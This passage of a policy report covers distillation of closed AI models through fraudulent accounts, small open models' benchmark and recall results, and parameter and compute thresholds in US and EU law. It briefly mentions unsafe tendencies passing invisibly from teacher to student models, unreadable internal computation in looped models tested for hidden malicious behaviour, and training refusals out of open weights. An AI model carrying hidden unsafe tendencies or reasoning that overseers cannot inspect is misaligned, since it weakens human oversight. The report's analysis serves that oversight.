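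Inspecting the training data is not enough either. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) presents evidence from two model families that a student can pick up unsafe tendencies from its teacher even when they are not visible in the training examples. It recommends testing how both models behave in ambiguous situations. Such tendencies are distinct from capabilities, but a regulator would want to know about both before allowing thousands of developers to build on an analog.

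If an analog failed such a test, its developer could remove dangerous material from the training data or train a weaker model. Either would make the analog less faithful to the frontier model, and the proposal's value for research depends on that faithfulness. Upadhyay and colleagues could accept less faithfulness on a few dangerous subjects and keep most of the benefit, but they would have to drop the requirement for identical data.

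### Training open models on the outputs of closed ones

Both the analog proposal and staging by access assume that a developer can sell access to its large model while keeping the model's full capability to itself. But distilling R1 into smaller models required only text, which a hosted model produces for every customer. Competitors can use that text to train a smaller model and publish its weights.

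In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also argued that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By September, Anthropic was accusing at least seven developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The largest campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, allegedly to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. By comparison, DeepSeek had used 800,000 samples to train R1's distilled models, although an exchange does not necessarily become a training sample.

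These are allegations by a competitor that also favours restricting chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune a long-running dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The US government has since taken Anthropic's side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and alleges that DeepSeek used it to train both R1 and V3. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. The two accounts do not directly contradict each other, because DeepSeek's statement covers the base model and the agencies'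 allegation covers the finished ones.

The number of exchanges measures effort, and Anthropic's February statement does not quantify how much capability the student models gained. The clearest measurement of such a gain is still DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models, in which the distilled one led by 26 points on AIME and 7 on GPQA. DeepSeek controlled the teacher model and could choose the best samples, so a competitor working through fraudulent accounts might gain less.

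Companies that sell access to a model can also reduce what student models learn from it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests rewriting the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did worse after training on the rewritten text, but they stayed within 3% of their usual accuracy when the teacher was only instructed to write in obscure technical language. Other researchers are developing better ways to learn from a closed model's outputs, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that such methods could also spread unsafe abilities.

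Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic measured this reduction itself, and the remaining data could still be substantial. If the number of exchanges fell by the same proportion, a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would still yield between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges.

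The new defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Customers still receive its final answers, which can be enough to teach a small model. For example, phi-1 learned to program partly from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Competitors may not need their own accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that they can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder for its developer to prevent.

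## Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B against GPT-5: what small models match and what they miss

R1's distilled models were strongest in mathematics and programming, but small models have since caught up on much broader tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B had matched GPT-5 by April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released it. Both are open, dense models, with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters respectively. They were still far behind GPT-5 on a test of factual knowledge.

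### Level on general tests, behind on facts

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines results from several tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. In April, these tests covered difficult science questions, scientific programming, command-line tasks and following detailed instructions, among other things. The company's AA-Omniscience test measures factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. The comparison used GPT-5 at its low and medium effort settings, which control how long it reasons before answering.

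| Model | Intelligence Index | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | −42 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 42 | −10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | −45 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 39 | −10 |

The small models did especially well on practical tasks. On the company's Agentic Index, which covers multi-step work and tool use, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 (medium) scored 46. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of the tasks in TerminalBench Hard, the command-line test, while GPT-5 (low) completed 27%. A year earlier, Gemma 3 had scored 10 on the Intelligence Index, and Alibaba's previous flagship, with 235 billion parameters, never scored above 30. But neither small model matched the leaders of April 2026, which scored 57, and GPT-5 has a higher effort setting than the two in the comparison.

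An AA-Omniscience score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, with declined questions counting as zero. For example, Inkling, a large open model from Thinking Machines Lab, got 40% right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It answered 63% of the remaining questions incorrectly instead of declining. That was about 38% of all questions, so its score was +2.

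The scores for Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 are harder to interpret, because they depend on how often a model declines to answer as well as how often it answers correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than GPT-5's −10. Qwen3.5 27B can have answered at most 29% of the questions correctly, since 29% right and 71% wrong gives its score of −42. The same calculation gives GPT-5 a maximum of 45%, but it could also have reached −10 with only slightly more correct answers than Qwen3.5 27B if it declined many more questions.

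Accuracy alone is a better measure of recall. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Inkling, which answered 40% of questions correctly, with Inkling Small, which answered 31% correctly. The company describes lower accuracy as typical of models with fewer total parameters. Inkling Small did better than Inkling on a test of long office-style tasks, and the two models used almost the same number of tokens per task on the Intelligence Index. The larger model's lead in recall therefore did not come from greater general ability or longer answers.

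The Qwen3.5 family shows a similar pattern. Its largest open model, with 397 billion parameters, scored only 3 points higher than Qwen3.5 27B on the Intelligence Index but 12 points higher on AA-Omniscience. It still trailed GPT-5 by 20 points on AA-Omniscience, so size may not explain the whole gap between the small models and GPT-5.

### The best models under 40 billion parameters in late 2026

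Small models continued to improve after April. By August, Qwen3.8 27B, a successor to Qwen3.5 27B with the same number of parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026). That was one point behind both GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters (753 billion), and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 63 times as many (1.7 trillion).

Artificial Analysis revises the Intelligence Index from time to time, so scores from different months are not always comparable. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, lists the four categories of version 5.0 as knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gave these scores in November 2026:

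| Model | Parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | 27 billion | 303 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, medium effort | 27 billion | 290 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, low effort | 27 billion | 283 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 billion (4 billion active) | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer, high effort | 30 billion | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 263 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 27 billion | 262 |
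| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 31 billion | 254 |

K2 Horizon 7B now scores higher than Gemma 4 31B, which has more than four times as many parameters and matched GPT-5 (low) seven months earlier.

### One parameter count, several levels of performance

Qwen3.8 27B appears four times in the table because its score depends on its effort setting, though all four scores come from the same downloaded file. It is one point behind K2 Horizon 7B without reasoning and 40 points ahead of it at the highest effort.

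In the April comparison, reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 37 to 42, but the model wrote about four times as many tokens. The estimates of inference compute below assume about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token a model wrote, and exclude the tokens it read.

| Model and setting | Active parameters | Tokens written | Estimated compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
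| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 27 billion | 98 million | 5.3 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no reasoning | 27 billion | 25 million | 1.4 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B, reasoning | 3 billion | 100 million | 0.6 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 31 billion | 39 million | 2.4 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 31 billion | 7.1 million | 0.4 | 32 |

Qwen3.5 27B gained about 2.5 points for each doubling of tokens between its non-reasoning and reasoning settings, and Gemma 4 31B gained nearly 3. Reasoning can also make up for having fewer active parameters. Qwen3.5 35B A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, scored 37 with reasoning, which matched Qwen3.5 27B without reasoning and took less than half the compute.

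Very small models can use a lot of compute when they write many tokens. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that each of the four Qwen3.5 models under 10 billion parameters wrote more than 230 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, significantly more than the leading models. For the 9-billion-parameter model, that comes to at least 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over three quarters of what Qwen3.5 27B used with reasoning. Some of the apparent progress of small models therefore comes from running them for longer.

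A developer fixes a model's size at release, but each user decides how much inference compute to spend. With open weights, the developer can't limit that compute afterwards. As with R1's distilled models, a test at low effort would underestimate what users could get from the model.

### Looped models: more computation from the same parameters

Most models use more inference compute by writing more tokens. A looped transformer instead passes each token through some of its layers (stages of calculation) several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Thinking Machines Lab released an open looped transformer, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026.

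Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Each token goes through the first and last blocks once and the two middle blocks three times, for a total of 48 layer passes. The model is also a mixture of experts, so it has three plausible sizes: 26.4 billion total parameters, 3.4 billion active ones, or 5.4 billion if each active parameter counts every time the model uses it.

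The company says Inkling 2 Mini beats other open models under 100 billion parameters on several programming tests, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 20 on the November version of its Intelligence Index and placed it among the best models for its number of active parameters.

Thinking Machines also built a research version in which the number of passes can vary. The length of task the model could do without writing out its reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of chained logical operations, the model kept improving up to ten passes, although its training had used at most five. Token counts leave out this extra computation, and nobody can read it. However, the company reports that the model's written reasoning was shorter but still legible, and that tests for hidden malicious behaviour showed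 no noticeable deterioration.

Looping does not seem to help a model store more facts. Slides from the ASAP Seminar describe an experiment with invented biographies, each with a name and five randomly chosen details, such as a birth date and an employer. Because the details were random, a model could only memorise them. Researchers trained small models with one pass or four, showed them each biography 1,000 times, and found that both kinds had the same storage capacity. These models had at most 40 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones, but it fits the April comparison, in which raising GPT-5's effort from low to medium added 3 points on the Intelligence Index and none on AA-Omniscience.

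### Why facts take up parameters

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem it has never seen, but not the year a provincial museum opened. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is based on this difference. If a model can infer only that the museum opened between 1500 and 2025, identifying the right year takes about 9 bits of information (log₂ 526), and better training methods don't reduce that number.

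Li cites research estimating that models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, storing the year something opened takes two to five parameters. A model with 27 billion parameters could hold at most about 7 to 14 gigabytes of facts, and one with 397 billion at most about 100 to 200 gigabytes. Actual models hold less, because they also need parameters for language and reasoning.

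To measure recall, Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many of the easiest came from GPT-5. Harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or asked for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li used six models as landmarks, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and placed a question in a tier if that tier's landmark answered it and the next smaller one did not. The seventh tier was for questions none of them answered. Li later dropped 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311.

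He then tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted the line

accuracy = α × log₁₀(N) + β,

where N is the total parameter count in billions and α and β are fitted constants. The slope α was 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters answered about 16% more of the questions, and doubling the size added nearly 5 percentage points. The fit had an R² of 0.91, which means that differences in size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

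### Recall has not followed the densing law

Li also tested whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. He added the release date to the formula and fitted it to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the density of factual knowledge doubled every 3.5 months, as the densing law has it for general capability, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by

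0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points, every month. (The slope is 0.149 here because the set of models is slightly different.) The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may well be zero.

For comparison, Li fitted the same formula to scores that developers had published for other tests.

| Test | Models | R² with size alone | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
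|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

Size predicts scores best on the two tests of pure recall, where scores for models of a given size have hardly changed over time. On GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, scores for models of a given size rise by about 24 points a year. This difference could explain why Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 on general tests but lagged behind it on tests of factual knowledge.

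The R² of 0.91 is probably somewhat too high, because Li selected questions in a way that favoured a correlation with size. He dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark model had answered them and a larger one had not. He reasoned that such questions are usually ambiguous, but the rule would also remove some sound questions that larger models are no better at answering. OpenAI's SimpleQA, which was not filtered this way, gave almost the same R², though from only ten models.

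Reasoning improved recall slightly, raising accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points across 30 comparisons of a model with and without it. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply facts it never stored.

### Replication and the limits of the evidence

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Li. Benjamin and Lawrence, the researchers who criticised the densing law, reran his analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems in the first version. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the text said it did not, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

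Correcting both problems had the largest effect on Li's estimates of the size of closed models, which he had calculated by running the formula backwards. His estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and Benjamin and Lawrence did not trust the corrected figure either. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised paper gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

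The finding that recall at a fixed size stayed nearly flat over time held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence got the same result when they controlled for developer and model family, when they excluded the landmark models, and when they used either scoring method. They point out that this doesn't refute the densing law as a whole, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover factual recall.

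Size is still only a rough guide to what an individual model can recall. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so a model that recalls as much as a typical one with 30 billion parameters could have from about 9 billion to 96 billion. Some models fall outside the interval. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B recalled as much as a typical model with 490 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, recalled as much as one with 18 billion.

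Part of this spread comes from refusals, because Li's scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%, so Sonnet 4 may have stored just as many facts. This matters for release decisions because someone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing.

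Training data matter too. In a subset of 78 questions about places and institutions, English Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of models that knew the answer. Li concludes that models learn a fact when enough documents state it, and that the subject's general fame is not enough. For example, thousands of documents name a famous bridge, but few of them mention the year it opened.

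### Total parameters predict recall better than active ones

Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted recall better than active parameter count did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if a model's facts are spread over all its experts, because the model uses different experts for different questions.

The difference between the two counts is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Benjamin and Lawrence note that most of the models had between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² even when predictions are fairly good. Using the first version's results, they found that the typical error when predicting a model's size from its recall was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, about 13% worse.

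General capability doesn't follow either count reliably, even within one family. These are the April scores for four Qwen3.5 models:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 45 |

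Among the Qwen3.5 models compared here, the 27B has the fewest total parameters but the most active ones. It scored 5 points higher than the 35-billion-parameter model and 3 points lower than the largest, so a developer staging this family by either count would have ranked it wrongly. A rule meant to limit stored knowledge should use the total parameter count.

### Whether search can replace stored knowledge

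A model that can't recall a fact may be able to look it up. Li cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts but retrieval succeeded. Retrieval means software finds relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. Li excluded scores achieved with search or other tools from his benchmark comparison, since a model with a search engine can answer correctly without having stored the answer.

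This is good evidence that looking things up helps with obscure facts, but it does not show that search would bring Qwen3.5 27B level with GPT-5. A model also needs some background knowledge to choose a good query and notice when a source is wrong. The small models are, however, strong at multi-step work with tools, which searching requires. Their lack of stored facts is therefore likely to matter least when the information is easy to find online, and most when it is scattered, unpublished or hard to recognise as relevant.

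### What size still indicates about misuse

Some kinds of misuse depend more on recall than others. Breaking into a computer system mostly requires working through many steps and reacting to the results, and small models have improved quickly at such tasks. But if a harmful project depends on obscure technical details that an attacker can't easily look up, a model with more total parameters is more likely to supply them. Parameter count may therefore still indicate how much specialist knowledge a model stores, although Li's questions covered founding years and computer scientists, not dangerous subjects.

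A small model can also store a great deal about one subject. At 2 bits per parameter, a million facts of 100 bits each would take up 50 million parameters, or less than 0.2% of Qwen3.5 27B. Size limits how much a model can store, but the training data determine which subjects it covers. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the data, and someone with the weights can try to add it by fine-tuning. A low parameter count is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks any particular piece of dangerous knowledge.

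Size also affects who can run a model. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.2, which scored one point higher in August, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least 19 such chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched GLM-5.2's score, needs at least 43. Compressing the weights reduces all of these figures, enough that an ordinary buyer can run the smallest model. Willison runs Qwen3.8 27B on his laptop, and Inkling 2 Mini, whose weights take up about 20 gigabytes, needs a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory.

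Hardware costs keep most people from running GLM-5.2, but they offer almost no protection when a model can run on a laptop. A schedule that releases models from smallest to largest would still have put Qwen3.8 27B in a much earlier stage than GLM-5.2, even though the two scored nearly the same on the Intelligence Index.

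## Parameter and compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers, like OpenAI, started with parameter count. Rules written in the United States and Europe in 2023 and 2024 included minimum parameter counts in their definitions, but tied the heaviest duties to training compute. California and New York have since passed laws that set no minimum parameter count. Training compute is a better measure of capability than parameter count for small models trained on very large amounts of text. It is little better for distilled models, and the capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute rises every year.

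### The parameter minimum in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, created a legal category called the dual-use foundation model. To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, apply to many contexts and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

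Most of this definition rightly concerns the dangerous performance someone could get from a model by altering it. But a model had to meet every condition, so one with 9 billion parameters fell outside the category however dangerous it was. "Tens of billions" also has no exact lower limit, and the order did not specify whether it meant total or active parameters, although "contain" suggests the total. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that AI researchers often used the term "foundation model" without any minimum parameter count.

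The order required developers to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests to the government. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. This thousandfold difference implies that risk depends on the subject of the training data as well as on the amount of computation.

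The parameter minimum made no practical difference at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because a 9-billion-parameter model would need about 1,900 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The minimum could have mattered at the biological threshold, which a 7-billion-parameter model reaches after 2.4 trillion tokens. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

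### How Europe replaced a billion parameters with 10²³ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition of these models contains no number, but Recital 98, an explanatory passage that the European Commission quotes in its guidance, states that models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data should count as general enough.

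Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The Commission preferred training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. It also called compute an imperfect proxy for capability and left room to change its approach.

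Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the draft had proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10²³ were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

To justify the final figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with very roughly a billion parameters each. Four of them show why the change of measure mattered:

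| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |

Model A is the largest of the eight and took the least compute. Model C is the smallest, but its developer trained it on 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. A threshold of a billion parameters would cover model A but not model C, while the compute threshold does the reverse.

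The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below the threshold still qualifies if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

### Thresholds for the most powerful models

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the stricter European threshold. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Openly licensed models above this threshold also lose an exemption from some documentation duties.

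Parameter count remains a secondary criterion under the EU AI Act. The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists the number of parameters among these criteria, along with dataset size, training compute, and the model's input and output types.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act originally had a different definition, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopted California's almost word for word, including the 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027,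 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Rule | Measure | Threshold | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, definition (revoked) | Parameters | "At least tens of billions" | One of several conditions |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting (revoked) | Training compute | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | Parameters | 1 billion | Sign of a general-purpose model |
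| Commission guidelines | Training compute | 10²³ | Sign of a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Training compute | 10²⁶ | Definition of a frontier model |

Both states require developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, but neither requires them to release models in stages. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deployment, so the requirement also covers open weights. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to include their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A small company could therefore publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations with little more than a description of its intended uses, languages and restrictions.

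### A 27-billion-parameter model under the European threshold

Training compute takes account of long training on a lot of text, which parameter count leaves out. Suppose a developer trains a dense model the size of Qwen3.5 27B on 36 trillion tokens, as many as models C and E received. The usual formula gives

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1, was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It has 25 times as many total parameters as the 27-billion-parameter model but used little more than half the compute, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active for each token and it trained on less text. Ranking the two by compute therefore puts the smaller model first, which is more sensible than ranking them by parameter count, given how well small models performed in 2026.

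Both models are nevertheless below 10²⁵ FLOP, so European law does not presume that either poses systemic risk. The 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold and 617 trillion to reach the American one. Even very large open models may be below 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active, so its main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Unless Moonshot trained it on far more text than was used for models C and E, or used a lot of compute in later training, K3 is not a frontier model under either state's law.

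Training compute is also harder to check than size, because the weights do not reveal how many tokens the developer used. The European Commission lets providers choose their own method of estimation and accepts an error of up to 30%. One option is to count operations with the formula above. The other is to work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation.

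An auditor could compare the two estimates or ask for a data centre's records. If the developer shares neither, outsiders have to rely on its word.

### Compute spent on a teacher

Whether a compute threshold can deal with distillation depends on whose computation counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, though the Commission lists exceptions.

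A developer that generates private synthetic data for training must count the compute used to generate it, including samples it threw away. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. It also does not have to count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

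The 32-billion-parameter student model distilled from R1 shows how much compute this last exception leaves out. Fine-tuning the student took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one pass. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating its 4.3 billion training tokens with a model the size of R1 took another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If DeepSeek generated ten solutions for each one it kept, generation took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the teacher's base model took about 800 to 3,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning and generation combined, and the base model's training doesn't count towards the student's total.

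The exception is practical because a student model's developer often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the teacher, particularly if a competitor trained it. One teacher can also have many students, and adding its full training compute to each of them would put a tiny, weak student above the threshold just because it was trained on a few answers from a very large model.

A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for the result as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the Qwen and Llama models used far less than that, although it greatly improved their performance in mathematics.

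### Whether California and New York cover distilled models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as finally enacted, define a frontier model by the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an existing foundation model. Neither definition mentions distillation, the teacher model's compute or the generation of synthetic data. On the most natural reading, a distilled student model counts as a frontier model only if its own training, including that of the base model it started from, took more than 10²⁶ operations.

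The earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), covered any model made by distilling a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The amendment removed this provision and a requirement that other frontier models cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

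The provision had its own weaknesses. In the earlier bill, the New York State Senate defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Someone would have had to test the smaller model and decide whether its capabilities were similar enough for the law to apply. The $5 million minimum would also have excluded much distillation. One pass of fine-tuning for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 would take a single A100 chip about a month at full speed and cost thousands of dollars at most.

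Under the final laws, a company could train a model above 10²⁶ operations, keep it private and release only a model distilled from it. Both states would still require a large frontier developer to assess the risks of using the larger model internally and to send summaries to the state, by default every three months. But the company would not have to publish a transparency report for the distilled model, the only one whose weights the public could download.

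Compute totals also leave out the quality of the training data and the computation users run for long reasoning after release. Phi-4's training, for example, used less than a tenth of the compute at which European law presumes systemic risk.

### What falling compute requirements do to a fixed threshold

Even if developers reported compute perfectly, a threshold set today would correspond to a different level of capability in two years, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI later estimated a faster, sixfold fall each year, though with wide uncertainty.

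Take a capability that a developer can reach only with 10²⁶ FLOP at the start:

| Time elapsed | Compute needed if it halves every 8 months | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would need only 10²⁵ by about the end of 2026 at the faster rate, or by late 2027 at the slower rate. European law begins to presume systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. After two years at the faster rate, the 27-billion-parameter model described above would have used twice the compute needed for that capability.

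These rates describe progress across the field. Estimates of the catch-up rate, at which later developers match an existing model with less compute, are higher still. This is to be expected, because later developers know the result is possible, can use published methods and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is more relevant to decisions about releasing weights, because it determines how soon someone can publish a model under the threshold that does what only a regulated model could do before.

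As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold will also capture models that are no longer among the best. European law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms that this level will move over time. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore use benchmark results to argue that the model is no longer near the frontier, but the provider bears the burden of proof. It can't avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards it has added. The Commission can change the threshold.

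No single adjustment solves both problems. Raising the threshold would spare models that have fallen behind, but it would also exempt more models with dangerous capabilities. Dividing the European threshold by six each year, to hold capability roughly constant, would bring it to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. Model E, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, used more compute than that, so regulators would have to deal with many small models that are almost certainly harmless.

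### The SB 1047 veto and the dispute over compute

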